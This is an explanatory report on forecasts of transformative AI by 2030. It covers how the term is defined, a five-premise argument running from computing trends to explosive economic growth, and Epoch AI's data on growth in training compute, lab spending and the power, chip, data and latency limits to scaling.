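# Transformative AI this decade: the argument from computing trends to economic transformation

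## What transformative AI means and how the argument for it runs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out this definition in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Many forecasters now expect it soon, some by about 2030. Their main argument starts from the growth in the computing power that companies put into AI and ends with a world economy growing about ten times faster than today.

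Economists have taken up the idea too. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The statement describes a possibility, not a forecast, and one of the laureates who signed it, Daron Acemoglu, has published a very small estimate of AI's effect on output. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts his estimate slightly below its own mildest scenario, in which AI makes GDP 1.6% higher by 2030.

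### What counts as transformative

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough definition, then added a more detailed one because the comparison leaves so much to judgment. Under the detailed version, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
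- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The description about jobs refers to what AI is able to do, so AI could meet it well before growth statistics changed. The other two are harder to check at the time, since people would have to agree afterwards on what had driven the transition. Karnofsky admitted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met any description on the list would quite likely also pass the rough test.

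Most readers thought the definition required less change than it does. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds like Karnofsky's definition but usually means something much smaller. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Consultants can also mean much less by "transformative". Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, wrote that an Accenture report went furthest, and its "transformative effect on growth" was a doubling of growth rates in developed countries.

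In a footnote to the clarification, Open Philanthropy explained that developments in AI over the next few decades might more or less settle that the full impact would come, even if it came later. Similarly, the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been close to guaranteed by 1810, when most people had yet to feel them. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2030" can therefore mean either that the systems will exist by 2030 or that the economy will already have changed by then, and years could separate the two.

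Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clear up the confusion by dividing the term into three levels. Every level requires practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. *Narrowly transformative* AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Plain *transformative* AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. *Radically transformative* AI would also change the long-run trend in measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Only the radical level matches what Karnofsky meant by "transformative AI", so two widely used definitions of the term describe events of different sizes. This report always uses Karnofsky's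 definition.

### The version in growth rates

A definition that compares AI with the industrial revolution is hard to use in forecasts, and later work often replaced the comparison with a number. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast of transformative AI, used both. On the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described it as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. According to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), her draft report used the term for AI that makes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow by about 20 to 30% a year. Davidson defined "explosive growth" as 30% a year, the top of that range.

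World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. The table shows what each candidate threshold would mean if growth held at that rate.

| Growth a year | Output doubles in about | Output after ten years | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times as large | World average since 1900 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times | Most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, for 2030 |
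| 20% | 4 years | 6 times | Lower end of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | Davidson's explosive growth |

Davidson illustrated the last row with electrification. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. At ten times the pace, this would have taken seven years, including the wiring, the new factories and the retraining as well as the inventions.

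Other economists set the bar lower. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets it at growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) of at least three to five times the historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. If that average is roughly 1% a year, the threshold is 3 to 5%. A decade of such growth would be very fast for any rich country, but still far below 30% a year. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, predicts transformative growth but dismisses explosive growth as science fiction. Two economists who both predict "transformative AI" can therefore disagree about the growth rate by a factor of six or more.

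### Neighbouring terms

Forecasts of transformative AI often appear alongside forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and full automation. *AGI* usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. *Superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Full automation* means that machines can do every economically valuable task more cheaply than people, so it includes physical work and cost, which the other two definitions leave out. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* (2023) distinguishes transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, from AGI and superintelligence, which are defined by their capabilities.

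Either AGI or transformative AI could exist without the other. Karnofsky imagined systems that read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, while lacking many other human abilities. Those systems would be transformative AI but not AGI. A system that could do any intellectual task but cost $10,000 an hour to run (an invented figure) would be AGI, but most employers would go on hiring people.

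Even specialists use the term "transformative AI" in different ways. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to a conference volume to assume something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and to work out its effects. They used "transformative AI" to mean the assumed capability, not the effects.

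This distinction matters when comparing forecasts. Suppose one forecaster predicts AGI in 2031 and another predicts full automation in 2045. They may not disagree. The second might also expect AGI in 2031, but think full automation will take another fourteen years because it depends on robots, cheap chips and regulation.

### Units

Forecasters who start from computing power measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of operations a company uses to train a model, that is, to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. *Inference compute* is what the company then uses to run the trained model for its users. Training takes a large amount of compute, mostly once. Inference compute grows with every question users ask and every hour an AI agent works, so the amount available determines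 how much work the model can do across an economy.

People easily confuse FLOP, a total count of operations, with FLOP per second, which is a speed. In a made-up example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running continuously for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters usually talk in *orders of magnitude*, each a factor of ten. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold increase.

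*Doubling time* is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year, so its doubling time is six months. For any yearly growth factor *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. At the fourfold rate, a quantity grows by an order of magnitude about every 20 months, and by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024, or roughly three orders of magnitude, over five years.

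*Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report, explains why it makes sense to count operations when the thing of interest is AI's effect on the world. If compute is a key bottleneck to progress, people can use a quantity they can measure in place of one they can't.

### The argument in five premises

1. The computing power used to train leading AI models keeps growing quickly until about 2030.
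2. More computing power gives better models.
3. Better models do economically valuable work.
4. AI that can do such work speeds up AI research, which brings still better models sooner.
5. When machines do enough of the world's work, growth rises across the whole economy.

If all five hold, and hold strongly enough, world output starts growing several times faster than it does now.

Measurements support the early premises much better than the late ones. The past growth in training compute is a measured trend, though its continuation to 2030 is a projection. The evidence that more compute produces better models (premise 2) comes from *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to experiments that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. That error is mostly error at predicting text, so the premise also requires that lower error lead to useful ability. Researchers have measured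 valuable work (premise 3) on test tasks and in some workplaces, but applying those results to whole occupations is an extrapolation. They have also begun to measure speed-ups in AI research (premise 4), but whether those can lead to further speed-ups is a matter of theory.

The last premise rests almost entirely on theory, because no economy has ever handed most of its work to machines that can fully replace people, so there is no trend to extend. Davidson argues that standard growth models often predict explosive growth once an economist adds the assumption that AI can replace human workers. The AEI article makes the fair objection that the further economists take a model from the setting they built it for, the more likely it is that one of its simplifications is no longer harmless.

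The argument from computing trends is also newer than the term "transformative AI". Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that extrapolating trends gave him little to go on, and he relied mostly on long conversations with a few AI researchers, including Amodei.

The conclusion could hold without the premise about faster AI research. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Nearly all of that growth comes from machines doing existing work, while AI's help with research in general adds well under 1% to labour productivity. Their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and they call this result a likely lower bound. It therefore shows that fast growth doesn't require the feedback, but leaves open how strong the feedback is. Other versions of the argument depend almost entirely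 on that feedback. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, concentrates on AI that automates everything people do to advance science and technology, which need not be good at most ordinary jobs first.

The argument also doesn't need the premise about economic growth under the 2016 definition, because AI-driven weapons or surveillance could transform the world without changing output much. It does need that premise if transformative AI is defined by a growth rate.

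Faster AI research mainly changes when transformative AI arrives. Arguments about catastrophic risk depend on that date because making powerful AI safe and building institutions to govern it take years. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, that work has to succeed with roughly the methods and laws that exist now, whereas a later arrival leaves time to find better ones.

### Why multiplying the premises can mislead

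Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so that person should apparently put only about 33% on the conclusion. The calculation is a useful warning because a chain of plausible steps feels much stronger than it is.

But the product is right only if 80% is the chance of each premise *given that the earlier ones are true*. People tend to estimate the chance of each premise by itself, which differs whenever the premises share a cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that deep learning keeps working well, in which case each premise independently has a 95% chance of holding, and a 25% chance that it runs into trouble, in which case each has a 35% chance. Each premise by itself still has an 80% chance, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But the chance that all five hold is now 0.75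 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵, or about 58%. Once the first four have come true, the fifth has about a 95% chance, because deep learning has then almost certainly kept working well.

In a well-known real case, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Alignment Forum's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that after Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets gave him 75%, while Silver's numbers for the remaining two implied 25%. The low starting figure may have been reasonable, but it was a mistake to treat the late stages as coin flips even if Trump had survived the early ones. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the sixth stage, a fight at the convention, never took place, so one of the supposedly necessary stages was unnecessary.

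Including unnecessary steps also lowers the estimate for the AI argument. If faster AI research isn't required, four independent steps, each 80% likely, have a 41% chance of all holding. A separate route to the same outcome, such as a new method that needs far less computing power, would raise the total to about 50% if it had a 15% chance of its own.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, ranging from 16% to 95%, and got 0.4%. They conceded that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they named two dangers, neglecting parallel paths and using probabilities that ignore the earlier steps. They believed they had avoided both, and in places they clearly tried. For instance, they assigned higher risks of war and regulation to worlds where AGI is close. Their definition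 was also much harder to meet than Karnofsky's. "Transformative AGI" had to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and to be deployed at scale, so cheap and capable robots were one of the ten steps. An AI that only automated science could meet Karnofsky's definition without such robots, so the 0.4% is weak evidence about transformative AI in his sense.

The multiplication rule is exact, and the trouble lies in the numbers people put into it. Some critics would still reject the method, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls it "a doomed methodology", but that seems too strong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that counting routes has a similar problem. Ten independent routes at a modest-sounding 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one works.

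Davidson's own estimate used only two links. He put the chance that human-level AI arrives in time to produce explosive growth this century above 30%, and the chance that such AI then produces it above one third, which gives a combined chance of at least 10%. Using two links leaves less room for errors to compound, and it makes clear that he was unsure whether even human-level AI would produce explosive growth.

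## How fast computing power for AI has grown

The argument's first premise is about the computing power that companies use to train leading AI models. Most of the evidence on its past growth comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of more than 3,700 AI models. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the largest known training runs since early 2023 suggest growth closer to threefold. Over four years, compute would grow 625-fold at the faster rate and 81-fold at the slower one.

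### Estimating training compute

Leading companies often don't publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, describes two main methods.

One method is to count the operations. A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its *parameters* are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much, so four more operations. This gives the usual formula:

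training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If a model is trained on the same data more than once, the tokens count each time. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

The other method starts from the hardware:

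training compute ≈ chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

*Utilisation* is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. In large training runs it is usually 30 to 50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

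2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI also had to guess the number format, which affects a chip's peak speed. It prefers counting operations when it has the details, since that avoids guessing the utilisation.

For some recent models neither method works, so Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by comparing its scores on many benchmarks with those of models whose compute is known. It warns against using these estimates to study whether compute improves benchmark scores, because that would be circular.

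The errors in these estimates can be large. Epoch AI labels each record "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning the true value is probably within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30, respectively. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

### The trend in Epoch AI's database

In 2024, Epoch AI analysed the growth in computing power for AI in several ways and recommended summarising it as four to five times a year. The exact rate depends on which models the analysis includes.

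The broadest group is *notable* models, meaning those that set a benchmark record, were widely cited, had historical importance or gained many users. Compute for these models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024. Our World in Data, using the same database in December 2026, puts the yearly factor since 2010 at 4.3.

*Frontier* models are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Their training compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year over the whole period, but only 4.2 a year after about 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small relative to the chips available, so researchers could scale up quickly at first,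 but growth slowed once they needed large dedicated clusters.

Compute for notable language models grew even faster, by 9.5 times a year from June 2017 to May 2024, probably because these models started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. The largest caught up around 2020, and growth among the top ten then slowed to about 5 times a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, still puts growth for frontier language models since 2020 at 5 times a year, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives an interval of 4 to 6.

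### More money, better chips and longer runs

Companies can increase training compute by spending more on chips, buying chips that do more per dollar, or running them for longer. According to Epoch AI's November figures, the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Together, these would increase training compute by a factor of about 5.2 a year, close to the measured trend.

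The cost of a training run already reflects its length, since a run that lasts twice as long uses the chips for twice as long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Dividing the annual growth in cost, a factor of 3.5, by 1.4 gives a factor of 2.5 for the growth in spending on chips that run at the same time.

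| What has grown | Rate a year | Share of the total growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money spent on chips running at once | 2.5 times | Just over half |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 times | About a quarter |
| Length of training runs | 1.4 times | About a fifth |
| All three multiplied | 5.2 times | |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs, but that seems too high. To explain a third of 4.8-fold annual growth, runs would have to become about 1.7 times as long each year. The ranking agrees with Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), which names the quantity of hardware as probably the most important driver since 2018.

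The split is rough, partly because the rates cover different periods. The rate for better chips is the least steady. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Older data give a slower rate. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year, so a dollar of hardware bought about 1.26 times as much performance each year.

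Their result also suggests that bigger clusters and longer runs can't account for all the growth. Doubling every nine months means growing 2.5 times a year, and runs that lengthen by 1.4 times a year raise this to only 3.5 times. Training across several clusters at once, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Four quantities that people confuse

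"AI compute is growing at such-and-such a rate" can refer to at least four things, and they grow at different speeds.

| Quantity | Newest rate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5 times a year since 2020 | 5 months |
| Total stock of AI chips, by computing power | 3.3 times a year since 2022 | 7 months |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024 | 9 months |
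| Capacity to run models for agent work | 4.6 times in one year | 5 to 6 months, if it continued |

The largest training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while, because a company can use a bigger share of the chips or run them for longer, but neither the share nor the running time can keep increasing forever.

Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, but that average includes 2023, when the amount added each quarter grew roughly sixfold. Since then, quarterly additions have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive.

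If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the total stock of computing power will fall towards the same rate. Suppose an industry starts from nothing and installs 10 units of computing power in its first year, 25 in its second, 62.5 in its third and 156 in its fourth. The stock grows 3.5 times in the second year, 2.8 times in the third and 2.6 times in the fourth, even though additions grow 2.5 times every year. Extrapolating the stock's 3.3-fold annual growth could therefore overstate how many AI workers the world could run in 2030.

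Counting operations also misses part of the improvement in running models. To produce each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, so it often spends more time moving data than calculating. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, used that index and found that capacity for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The result covers only one year, but it suggests that forecasts of AI labour based only on FLOP could be too low.

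### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Training compute grew more slowly between two large OpenAI models than the fivefold annual trend would predict. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 47 times as much in three and a half years, or growth of 3.0 times a year. If compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, the largest model would now be at about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Astra's figure.

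The growth rate depends on which models are compared. The next table adds GPT-3 and Grok 4. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and it held the record before Astra, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

| From | To | Growth | Rate a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 67 times | 4.5 times |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25 times | 4.0 times |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
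| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 3,100 times | 3.6 times |

So the record kept growing about fourfold a year until mid-2025, and nearly all of the slowdown came after that.

Even if GPT-4 was unusually large for its time, that explains little of the low growth rate since its release. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4 used more than that, but less than fivefold annual growth would have reached. Measuring from the fourfold projection instead of from GPT-4 raises the later rate only from 3.0 to 3.3 times a year. Measuring from Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out in December 2023 and used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, gives 2.9.

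Missing data are a much better explanation. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of those are the newest leading models. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None comes from Anthropic, although Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra by 174 to 169 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. A higher score doesn't prove that a company used more compute, but Anthropic could well have trained a model with at least as much compute as Astra. One unreported training run of 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than three times Astra's compute, would bring growth since GPT-4 back to fourfold a year.

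The estimates are uncertain too. If the GPT-4 figure were wrong by a factor of 30, which its "speculative" label allows, the growth rate from GPT-4 to Astra could be as low as about 1.1 times a year or as high as about 8. An error that large is unlikely, but two models are too few to tell whether the true rate is three or five times a year. A trend fitted to many models is less sensitive to one bad estimate, though it is also limited by the missing data.

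The low rate may also be real, because companies have found other uses for their chips. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, about 270,000 of them could complete Astra's training in 100 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run of Astra's size would have used less than a sixth of them. OpenAI could probably have trained a much larger model.

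In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to run models for users and half for research and development. In 2024, it spent most of its research compute on experiments rather than final training runs. Companies have also moved compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Epoch AI records training that starts from a finished base model separately when it can tell the stages apart, so its headline figure for a model may leave out some of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

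The comparison is therefore decent evidence that compute for the largest *known* training runs has grown more slowly since mid-2025, but weak evidence about the largest runs overall. It also doesn't show that AI companies are adding compute more slowly. OpenAI's total computing power, for example, roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Whether the slower growth in single runs matters depends on how much AI improves through experiments, reinforcement learning and running finished models for longer.

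### What the labs spend and how much of the world's compute they use

Spending is easier to follow than training runs, because companies report some of it to investors. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

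Spending and computing power don't grow at the same rate. At OpenAI, computing power has grown faster than spending because each new generation of chips does more per dollar. At Anthropic, spending may be growing faster for now. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's financial filing, says that $5 billion of the $9.9 billion third-quarter total was for short-term compute, which costs much more than the same compute under multi-year contracts. Some of the increase in Anthropic's spending therefore paid for faster delivery rather than more chips.

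Like OpenAI, Anthropic spends a large part of its budget on serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 compute costs were $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that three of the best-known AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used only about 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were running. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation.

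With Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier lab included, the total is probably still below half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38% of the world's working chips if 16 million were running. The rest goes to smaller developers, companies that run openly available models, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier labs may get only half of that.

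This leaves the labs some room to grow faster than the chip industry. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's stock of chips.

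## Whether the growth in computing power can last to 2030

Companies could probably carry out a training run of up to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Epoch AI reached that figure in 2024 by studying four limits on training: electric power, chip production, data, and the delays that arise when many chips work together. Such a model would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text. Most of the limits have loosened since 2024, and money now looks like a more likely obstacle.

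### Four physical limits

The table shows the largest single training run that each limit would allow by 2030, in Epoch AI's estimate.

| Limit | Ceiling (FLOP) | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | US data centre capacity grows 10 to 30% a year, and a company can train one model across several sites |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Output of AI chips grows 30 to 100% a year |
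| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Images and video can partly replace text |
| Delay between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Larger models can learn from more data at once |

Power limits how many chips a company can run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling and networking. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. The run would then need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts, which is about six times what a large aluminium smelter uses.

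Epoch AI thought one company could get that much. It assumed that US data centres would grow from 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW. If the leading company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, that run would have 8 GW. A single campus was unlikely to have more than 5 GW, so the company would have to link several.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, limited the supply of AI chips in 2024. Silicon wafers were not in short supply, since Nvidia's H100s took only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips. TSMC had been expanding its packaging capacity by 30 to 100% a year, and Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow at about the same rate. Its central estimate was that the leading company could use the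 equivalent of 100 million H100s for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Data matters because a bigger model needs more text to learn from. A common rule is that compute goes furthest with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting this into the formula for training compute gives, for *D* tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × (*D* / 20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*²

Training with ten times the compute needs only about 3.2 times the data. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI also counted images and video. It treated each image or second of video as 22 tokens, though it thought anything from 2 to 290 was plausible. This wide range is a large part of why the data ceiling is so uncertain. The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which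 AI models generate.

The last limit is training time. A model processes one *batch* of data and adjusts its parameters before starting on the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in sequence, forwards and then backwards, and the chips have to exchange results at every layer. On 2024 hardware this took at least 110 microseconds per layer for each batch, however many chips were used. Bigger batches reduce the number of batches needed, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each one adds little. A very large model would therefore need too many batches to finish training within a year.

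The lowest of the four limits determines how large a training run can be. Epoch AI simulated many combinations of plausible values, letting related ones vary together, since a world that builds many chips probably builds many power plants too. Power was likely to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. The 8 GW power estimate alone would allow nearly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but the combined figure is lower because any of the four limits could turn out tighter than expected. Epoch AI assessed only what was feasible, not whether anyone would pay for it.

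### The growth still needed

Computing power would have to grow 213-fold in 4.3 years, or about 3.5-fold a year, to get from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030. The next table compares this with the growth rates from the previous section.

| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Largest run at the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | Frontier language models since 2020 | 1 × 10³⁰ |
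| 3.5 times | Rate needed | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 3 times | GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.7 times | Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra | 9 × 10²⁷ |

Threefold growth would still get halfway to the target. The 1.7-fold rate would fall short by a factor of about 20, though missing data probably make that rate look too low.

Astra's training compute is also close to what the 2024 analysis would have predicted. Epoch AI started from a record of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed fourfold annual growth, which gives 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years. This comparison makes the trend look slightly more accurate than it was, because Gemini Ultra had set that record in December 2023, before the analysis.

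### How the physical limits have moved

AI's power use has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. In 2024 it estimated that AI data centres in North America would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW by 2030. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. The record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

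Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster still, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, in Tennessee, at 1.1 million H100 equivalents from July 2026, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. At 40% utilisation, Hyperion could complete a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁷ that growth of 3.5 times a year from Astra would require by then. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents for most of a year, roughly as many as manufacturers had sold in total by the end of 2025. To reach 20 million two years after Hyperion, the largest site (or group of linked sites) would have to grow 2.3 times a year, well below the current rate. However, some of the planned construction will be delayed.

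Since 2024, the combined computing power of each year's new AI chips has grown by a measured 2.5 times a year, in the upper half of the range Epoch AI projected that year. Epoch AI assumed that the number of chips would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's, which together imply growth of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the total installed capacity of leading chips would grow 2.3 times a year. Training runs can grow faster than that for a while, because a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of the installed capacity.

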